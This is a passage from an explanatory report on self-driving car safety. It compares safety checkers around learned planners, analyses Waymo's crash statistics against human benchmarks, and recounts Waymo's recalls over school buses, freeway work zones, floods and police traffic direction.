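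Waymo replied, in a statement quoted by Shirouzu, that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single large network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't just start over when that happens. Axios adds that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

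A fixed rule can block the right action in an unusual case. For example, a ban on crossing lane lines would have stopped Tesla's car from steering around the fallen bins in the demonstration for Musk. But a checker that catches an obvious collision course is useful even if it has no rule for most strange events, as long as it rarely interferes when it shouldn't. Human drivers may slow down when they are unsure, but the learned planners in Fail2Drive mostly did not, so developers can't assume a planner will.

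Wayve's position is less absolute than its slogans. Kendall agrees that a driving system must be "safe by design", and that developers can't just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its network, although Wayve has published little about how it works. Waymo also trains its model end to end, so the companies mainly disagree about whether the final check should be outside the network and able to overrule it.

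Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop, but he would not call either technology safer. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in a van but is still assessing it. Nissan's technology chief called the system the "most advanced" but found it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

### Reachable areas and calibrated uncertainty

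RSS is one of several ways to decide when to overrule a planner. Another is reachability analysis, which calculates everywhere another road user could be at each moment. The checker then rejects any plan that enters those areas. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 2. After one second, it could be anywhere from 6 to 11 metres further on, and after two seconds, anywhere from about 6 to 24 metres.

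These areas grow so quickly that they would soon cover the whole road. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a version by Althoff and colleagues that leaves out any behaviour for which the other driver would be solely to blame, much as RSS does. Either method can guarantee that the car won't cause a collision in the next one or two seconds.

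Another approach is to watch for signs that the software is in a situation it may handle badly. Suppose developers run several prediction networks on 1,000 ordinary situations and measure how much the predictions differ. They set an alarm at the level that only 50 of the situations exceed. If later situations come from the same mix, the alarm will go off in about 5 per cent of them. This calibration controls false alarms, but it doesn't limit how many dangers the alarm misses, because networks trained on similar data can all make the same wrong prediction.

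*AutoAgent0* cites two systems that connect such an alarm to a fallback. SODA-MPC switches to reachability-based control when the networks disagree too much. Fallback-Safe MPC monitors perception and chooses plans that always leave a fallback available, because an alarm is no help once the car has no safe response left.

### Seven safety systems around one planner

The October 2026 experiment in *AutoAgent0* compared several of these ideas on the same learned planner, SparseDriveV2. The test used 80 of Fail2Drive's pairs of routes, with one run per route. Besides AutoAgent0 itself, which combines a rule check with recovery manoeuvres chosen by a language model, the researchers tried six others:

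| System added to SparseDriveV2 | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 52.5% | 66.7 |
| RSS braking | 66.2% | 45.0% | 69.5 |
| Optimised speed on the planner's path | 55.0% | 42.5% | 67.7 |
| Optimised speed and steering | 65.0% | 47.5% | 62.7 |
| Slowing when the planner's scores are uncertain | 60.0% | 32.5% | 67.6 |
| AESOP: a language model chooses whether to continue or stop | 52.5% | 45.0% | 51.0 |
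| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 62.5% | 60.0% | 62.6 |
| AutoAgent0 | 82.5% | 85.0% | 80.7 |

None of the six raised the average success rate across both kinds of route. RSS braking lowered it from 63.8 to 55.6 per cent but slightly raised the driving score, which is consistent with a car that crashes less often but completes fewer routes.

The comparison is not a fair test of RSS as designed, in which nothing can overrule a decision to brake. In this experiment, a safety system's plan replaced the planner's only if it scored higher on a formula that also rewards progress. In one run, animals crossed the road and the RSS plan was to brake, but the planner's own plan scored higher, so the car kept going. It braked later and still collided.

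The uncertainty monitor failed differently. In a run with a pedestrian in the lane, its warning had to last for three updates in a row before the car would slow down. The warning didn't last that long, and the car hit the pedestrian.

AutoAgent0 also improved other planners. On the full set of changed routes, it raised UniAD's success rate from 27.6 to 69.0 per cent and BridgeDrive's from 75.0 to 85.3. On NavSafe-∞, a benchmark with realistic images and 280 dangerous scenarios, SparseDriveV2 went from 48.8 to 63.6 per cent. The ride became rougher, with the comfort score falling from 93.4 to 76.0.

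These gains were achieved in a simulator that paused whenever the language model was choosing a recovery manoeuvre. A typical request took 4.7 seconds, in which a real car at 50 km/h would travel 65 metres. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show a car would be safe during such a delay, and say a real car would need separate low-level safety control in the meantime.

### When stopping is not safe

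Most fallbacks stop the car, but braking can endanger the people behind. RSS therefore forbids a car to brake harder than the maximum that other drivers are allowed to assume. If that maximum is 8 metres per second squared and a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 10, it stops five metres sooner than a driver following at exactly the minimum safe distance has allowed for. A checker that brakes sharply for an object that isn't there can therefore cause a rear-end crash even when the road ahead is empty.

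A stopped car may be in a dangerous place, such as a railway crossing, the middle of a junction or a fast lane just after a bend. If a fire or rising water is approaching, the danger grows the longer the car stays there. In a simulator, usually the worst that happens to a stationary car is running out of time. In one of *AutoAgent0*'s examples, the system that adjusted only speed braked for an obstacle and stayed stopped until the time limit, while AutoAgent0 steered left around the obstacle.

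Moving again has risks too. AutoAgent0 completed more Fail2Drive routes when it could use its recovery manoeuvres than when it could only brake, but it also had more collisions. Waiting is sometimes the right choice, as on Fail2Drive's blocked roads.

Hasuo mentions an extension of RSS that allows swerving as well as braking, so the car can follow more closely and still avoid a collision. But the checker has to confirm that there is free space to the side for the swerve. A fallback that chooses between waiting, swerving and driving around also has to understand the scene, which requires the perception and judgement that a simple controller was meant to avoid. When AutoAgent0 finds no acceptable manoeuvre, it brakes, even if the braking plan fails the check.

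## Waymo's crash record: what driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to show that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Deaths are so much rarer that it is still unclear how the cars compare with human drivers on fatal crashes.

### How many miles a claim needs

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. Suppose a car has a chance $F$ of causing a death on each mile. Its chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $F$, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

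$$(1-F)^n=0.05$$

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)}\approx\frac{3}{F}$$

At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is about 275 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, gives an estimated rate of 1.02 for the first half of the year, which raises the requirement to 294 million. Both figures assume no deaths, and a single death would raise the second to about 465 million.

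Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for harder questions and for more common outcomes:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

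Waymo has driven further than every distance in the last two columns. The last row is for a 20 per cent difference between self-driving cars and human drivers, and a larger difference would take fewer miles to detect.

### Waymo's own comparison

In its September 2026 figures, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows are worked out from the percentages and differences it publishes:

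| Crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury crashes with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crashes with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
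| Front-to-rear injury crashes | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The gap between 183 and 1,024 is too large to be due to chance. Serious crashes are also clearly fewer, but with a count of only three, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. The numbers for single cities are smaller still. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about one time in seven.

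The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its own mileage is still small. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, it also weights each area by its share of Waymo's miles. For example, if Waymo drove 60 per cent of its miles in a district with five injury crashes per million miles and 40 per cent in a district with two, the benchmark would be $0.6\times5+0.4\times2=3.8$ per million miles.

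Waymo uses a published estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it counts every 68 crashes in the records as 100. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74 per cent below it instead of 82 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage in those rows.

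The comparison counts vehicles involved in crashes, regardless of fault. A collision between two human drivers counts twice because both vehicles contribute miles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Ignoring fault means that Waymo's total includes crashes it could not have prevented, but also that the company doesn't have to judge its own blame. The count excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its driving may have contributed, because police records don't list such vehicles either.

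### The insurance institute's count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used a different method. It started with the crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. These include trivial events that no ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park.

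The researchers removed minor crashes from the driverless total instead of adding unreported ones to the human total. They read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged every incident in which an airbag deployed to be reportable, and they kept the cases they marked "maybe". After they removed duplicates and incidents that were off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes, 736 remained. They judged 159 of these reportable, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo car without a human driver.

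For the human rate, they used police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, again without freeways:

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
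| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

For crashes with injuries, Waymo's overall rate was 81 per cent lower, close to the company's own figure.

The Austin result comes from two crashes, far too few to show that Waymo drives worse there. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48 per cent below the human rate, and with three it would have been 55 per cent above. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own benchmark, had 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

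The San Francisco results are harder to interpret. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there, by far the largest reduction among its older markets, while the institute found only 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are police-reportable may explain the institute's low figure. Waymo's human benchmark is also much higher, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with the institute's 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of that gap. Most of the rest probably arises because the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use.

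Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while its human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. The percentage reduction for each city therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. A harsher test compares Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 with the institute's overall human rate of 1.49, which isn't corrected for unreported crashes or weighted by street. Waymo's rate is still 55 per cent lower, although the years and the mix of cities don't match exactly.

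The institute's result also depends on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. Driverless Waymo cars account for 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 clear cases would give 0.5. The researchers left out 308 incidents, and Waymo would be no better than human drivers only if they had wrongly rejected about 139 of those. That seems unlikely, because the three researchers had to agree on each case or discuss it.

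Unexpected braking can get a car hit from behind. In the institute's data, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead in two crashes, a rate 91 per cent lower than for human drivers. Another vehicle hit them from behind in 13 crashes, a rate 40 per cent lower, but the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no difference. The data therefore give no sign that Waymo's caution causes extra rear-end crashes, and only weak evidence that its cars are hit from behind less often than human-driven ones.

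### Why deaths are still an open question

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, and says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the reports up to the end of 2024. This is weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, who would have been in only about one over the same 50 million miles. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

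The institute's data are a better comparison for Waymo than the national death rate that RAND used, which counts deaths on all roads, including freeways. The institute's data count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets, where human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, whoever was at fault. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant if Waymo's cars had been in none or one, but not if they had been in two or three. Waymo's cars were in three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, but that total doesn't show how many were fatal.

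### Average drivers, easier roads and empty cars

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's headline calls the bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car safe. Waymo replies that the average shows what happens on the road now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. (The company does compare its software with an attentive driver in simulation, using its NIEON model.)

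As a rough calculation, suppose impaired and distracted drivers accounted for half of all human injury crashes, and leaving them out removed their crashes from the benchmark but none of their miles. The benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 1.9, and Waymo's rate would still be 64 per cent lower than that. Waymo also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles and compared its cars with recent models as well as with all vehicles. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than the recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.

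Another objection is that Waymo drives on easier roads. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Leaving freeways out of the human figures corrects for some of this and weighting by district corrects for more, but neither adjusts for the time of day or the particular street. In the institute's sample, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Crashes on slow roads tend to be less severe, so some of Waymo's advantage on injuries may come from where it drives. It doesn't seem to have driven only at easy hours, since 41 per cent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. None of its cities has much snow, so the record doesn't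 cover winter driving.

Empty cars can explain only a small part of Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injuries. Waymo's cars often have nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in the institute's study, and 81 per cent of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when the car was occupied. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 per cent.

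### Who supplies the data, and what it mixes together

Waymo supplies both the crash counts and the mileage used to calculate its crash rate. Federal rules require it to report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate if reports seem to be missing, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The institute had to use Waymo's mileage too, so its study is an independent check on the crashes but not on the miles. Waymo publishes the underlying files, with the identifier of each federal crash report, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

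Companies had also redacted part or all of nearly every crash description that the institute's researchers read. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

The record pools several years of different software and hardware. Waymo says that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast, and that smaller slices would be statistically weaker. Its successive updates give some idea of the trend. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent in the figures to December 2025, and still 82 per cent in the June update (Waymo, 2026), which covered more than 220 million miles to the end of March. That update added three months and about 50 million miles.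 A doubling of the injury rate in those three months would have been visible, because it would have lowered the overall reduction to about 79 per cent.

A brief fault would not show up in the crash record. Waymo's fleet now drives about four million miles a week and has two or three injury crashes in that time. If a faulty update doubled that rate for a week before engineers withdrew it, the extra crashes would look like ordinary variation.

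Waymo's cars can also contact remote staff for more information when they meet a confusing scene. Waymo says an outside audit found that this arrangement is in line with industry practice and that the cars are still autonomous. Whether software or a person prevented a crash makes no difference to passengers and other road users, but it matters for judging the software, because the crash figures don't show how often a car asked for help or what it would have done without it. The federal reports don't fill this gap, since they put staff who advise a car and staff who steer it in the same category.

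### Driving faults that cause no crash

A car can drive dangerously or illegally for a long time without hitting anything. If a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus when no child is in the road, the crash rate doesn't change, although faults of this kind led to one of the company's recalls. The crash rate also excludes near misses, including those in which a person braked to avoid the Waymo car.

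A March 2026 article in The Verge notes that the federal data also rarely include incidents in which a driverless car obstructs other vehicles. It describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars handled difficult situations badly. That is a good argument about collisions, but it doesn't cover cases where a car handles a situation badly and everyone else gets out of its way.

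### One company's whole system

These statistics measure Waymo's whole service, including its sensors, perception, planner, onboard checks, remote staff and choice of streets, so they can't show how good the planner is by itself. Waymo says its cars are designed to avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction. A car that never speeds and always monitors the road would avoid many of the crashes human drivers cause, even if its planner were mediocre in unusual situations.

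The results also come from only one company, and Teoh and colleagues warn that they may not apply to other operators or to the cities Waymo enters next. Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023. The institute judged that its cars had been in 41 reportable crashes without a driver on board, but the researchers didn't have Cruise's mileage, so they couldn't calculate a crash rate.

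### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo decides whether its system is safe enough before each release, and says its crash statistics are not meant to establish this. It uses what it calls its safety framework. Engineers test every new combination of software and hardware, covering the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the service is run, then compare the results with acceptance criteria.

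Waymo then uses a safety case to check whether this process is adequate. A safety case is a formal argument, supported by evidence, that explains the system, how Waymo tested it and what the tests found. It breaks the possible hazards down along several dimensions and sets criteria for them. Its overall goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". A car could crash less often than human drivers do on average and still not meet this standard because of one serious hazard that engineers knew how to fix.

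The standard doesn't require perfection. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That supports early release if the cars are safer when released, which tests must establish beforehand.

Waymo later uses the crash record to check whether the process made the right decisions. This check takes months for injuries. For deaths, one version of the software would have to stay in use for roughly a year and a half without a death to reach 294 million miles, at about 50 million miles a quarter.

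## Waymo's recalls: school buses, closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses, driven into closed freeway lanes and entered a flooded road. Hardly any of this shows in the company's crash rate, because hardly any of it ended in a collision. The fullest public accounts are the recall reports that Waymo files with NHTSA. In a recall, a company declares a safety defect and explains how it will remedy it. Waymo owns all its driverless cars and usually remedies them with new software, so nobody has to take a car to a workshop. The table lists six recalls filed since the start of 2025:

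| Fault | Filed | Systems | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting chains, gates and similar barriers | 2025 | 1,212 | New software, in all cars by 26 December 2024 |
| Passing stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | New software, in all cars by 17 November 2025 |
| Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final remedy is ready |
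| Entering freeway construction zones | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | New software, in all cars by 29 June 2026 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving until a final remedy is ready |
| Not reliably obeying police who direct traffic | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | New software, in all cars by 6 November 2026 |

The figures for the first recall come from NHTSA's acknowledgement of it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) interprets the 4,488 vehicles in the last two recalls as the whole driverless fleet. In three of the six recalls, every car already had the new software when Waymo filed the report.

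### A new prediction method and the school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. While these are active, drivers must stop and stay stopped because children may be crossing. On most roads, this applies to traffic in both directions.

Waymo's cars also have features that keep them out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how these features led its cars to pass school buses:

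1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what the bus or another priority vehicle meant to do.
3. It concluded from this prediction that the car might be in that vehicle's way.
4. It drove on to clear the way, although the bus was still signalling.

The features were not new, but the problem appeared with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Perception seems to have worked, since the car was already yielding to the bus. The fault was in the prediction and in a decision rule that let a doubtful prediction outweigh a clearly visible stop arm.

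On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side. Waymo says the first known event caused by the new software happened the same day, but its report doesn't name a city and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, so this may or may not be the same event.

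NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged similar earlier incidents very likely. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while looking into a rise in such events, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranks keeping out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus.

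When Waymo filed the recall in December, it knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. The company believed the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents by 24 November, according to an email to Waymo from Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In one of them, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). At least seven of the 19 can't be among Waymo's 12 citations. Either they brought no citation or Waymo attributed them to another cause, and the recall report doesn't discuss them.

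### A wrong answer from Michigan

The cars kept passing school buses after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but doesn't regulate, began investigating the Austin incidents. Its preliminary March report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January.

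A school bus had stopped to pick up students on a street with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The weather was clear and it was daylight. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way:

1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. While it stood there, three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
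3. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance service a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo car.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

Nobody was hurt. The remote agent made the decisive mistake, but the software also contributed. The car stopped correctly, then consulted the agent, either because it could not determine whether the lights and arms were active or because it was required to check regardless. The NTSB doesn't say which. Nothing in the preliminary report suggests that the priority-vehicle fault had returned, and fixing that fault could not have prevented this violation, because the car moved off for a different reason.

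The NTSB also doesn't say why the agent gave that answer, or how good the video was. Four vehicles had driven past the bus by then, which might have made it look as if the bus was not signalling.

### What a remote human can and can't correct

The human fallback was a limited safeguard, even though people understand school buses, because the remote agent only answered one yes-or-no question about a scene in another state. The agent did not drive the car, watch the whole approach or decide what mattered. A wrong answer may lead the car to act with more confidence than its own perception would have justified.

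Even fairly careful remote agents can also become the main source of error in an otherwise reliable system, because the car refers the hardest cases to them. In an invented example, a fleet meets 1,000 signalling school buses and refers 50 of them to remote agents. If the agents are wrong one time in 50, they cause one violation. If the software is wrong one time in 2,000, it causes an average of about half a violation in the other 950 cases.

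If the agent had wrongly answered "Yes" about a bus that wasn't signalling, the car would only have waited a little longer, but the wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was loading children. A cautious design would therefore make "No" harder to act on, for instance by asking a second person or by keeping the car still as long as its own cameras detect an extended stop arm. The camera check would probably help more, because a second agent looking at the same poor picture might make the same mistake.

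Waymo has not published the rule it used in January. NHTSA had asked for it a month earlier. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency requested the criteria by which the software or a remote agent may decide to pass a stopped school bus. It also requested video of any remote assistance, a separate reconstruction of each incident showing the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, and further views of perception or planning where these did not explain the decision. Such records could show which of the three possible causes applied to each incident, but they are not public.

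The NTSB is also examining an incident that happened two days later and involved a bus on a route for students with special needs. It has not determined a probable cause for any of the Austin incidents.

### Whether the school-bus remedy worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises the agency's opening document. According to that document, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the new software. NHTSA is treating the total number of incidents as confidential.

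The violations may not have become more frequent, even though most came after the update. The fault had been on the road for only about two months before the update was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there were 12 violations in the eight weeks before and 20 in the first 16 school weeks after, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.25. NHTSA's statement shows that the update did not end the behaviour. The agency did not give a cause for the later cases, and its query is partly meant to find one.

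Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were on summer holiday for part of that time. Citations also depend on somebody recording the violation, and the event Waymo lists as the first of its kind did not lead to one.

A separate case is sometimes mentioned with these. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations, but neither has linked the collision to the handling of stopped buses.

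### Construction zones on freeways

The first known events on freeways happened in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo lists one such event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of such closures and responded to them.

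A similar failure occurred a month later, on 18 May, when seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the neighbouring lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall.

The report says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning error, in which the software gives too much weight to one danger and too little to another. The second is an error of perception, or of understanding what the signs and cones mean. Waymo says the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area it repeats the "and/or", so it is unclear from the record how many of the seven cars made each error.

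The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the seven, who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. This fits the explanation that the software was trying to avoid the merging traffic, but one passenger's impression is weak evidence of what the planner was doing.

In the planning part of the freeway fault, as in the school-bus fault, the software prioritised a sensible aim (not getting too close to other traffic, not blocking a bus) over a more important one. The school-bus recall covers only software from 20 August to 5 November 2025, because a particular release introduced the fault. The freeway recall covers systems going back to March 2022, which suggests that the weakness had been there all along and that the cars had not previously met the situations that exposed it, or not often enough for anyone to notice.

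The June remedy had several parts:

- The software became better at recognising freeway construction zones.
- It gave them more weight compared with other freeway hazards.
- The car slowed down when it detected that it might be in one.
- It responded better to emergency vehicles in such zones.
- Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures, and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered one.

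Some of these measures are for cases in which a car enters a zone despite the others. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

### November and California's freeway ban

After a remedy for nearly the same fault, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers describes. These incidents don't show whether the remedy reduced the rate, because Waymo has not said how far its cars drove on freeways or how many closures they passed correctly.

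The day after three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone, another tried to get past a rolling roadblock, also called a traffic break. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes how one or more highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can overtake while workers clear debris or a crash further on. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get by, until an officer blocked its way.

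California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the cars' repeated incursions into work zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both of Waymo's permits, for commercial service and driverless testing.

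The order covered only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere while continuing its service on city streets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as the second such halt in the state in 2026.

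Waymo filed the two newest recalls on 19 November. At the end of the month, it was still working on a final remedy for closed lanes, and freeway driving was still suspended. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) gives the company's account that "unusual circumstances" may lead a car to enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, and that no collisions or injuries resulted. The account leaves unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove in anyway.

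The absence of collisions is evidence of safety, and it fits Waymo's good record of avoiding them. But 11 events are few, and the main danger in a work zone is to people on foot who believe the lane is closed to traffic. Whether a car there hits anyone depends partly on where the workers happen to be standing.

### Police who direct traffic by hand

The other November recall did follow a collision. A Waymo car was obeying an officer who was directing traffic at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The recall suggests that the car did not keep waiting, as a human driver told to wait would if a truck passed between them and the officer.

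Perception was involved, because the car could no longer detect the officer. But a blocked view is normal in traffic, so the software also has to remember an instruction and decide how long it applies. The public account doesn't separate the roles of perception, memory and that decision, or mention remote assistance.

Waymo finished updating its cars for people directing traffic at intersections on 6 November, a few days before the rolling roadblock incident. Both situations require a car to put a police officer's directions above the usual rules, but on the freeway the direction came from a patrol car's movements.

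### Water that the car detected

The flood recall points most clearly to planning. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and went on. The water was too deep, but the report doesn't say what happened to the car, only that entering such water can lead to loss of control.

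There was probably still some uncertainty about the water's depth, because cameras and lasers detect the surface of water more easily than its depth. The planner had to choose a safe action despite that uncertainty. Slowing down is a compromise between driving on and stopping that works for many hazards, but on a flooded road it suits only shallow water. A car that slows down but keeps going will still enter deep water, so the planner should make it stop or turn around if there is a serious chance that the water is deep.

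The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. These restrictions prevent some encounters with flooded roads but don't improve the car's decision when it meets one. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still missing and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

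### Why the next case can escape the fix

Engineers can replay the seven Bay Area drives in simulation and change the software until all seven cars stay out of the closed lanes. This step is necessary, but it tests the fix only on the drives used to develop it.

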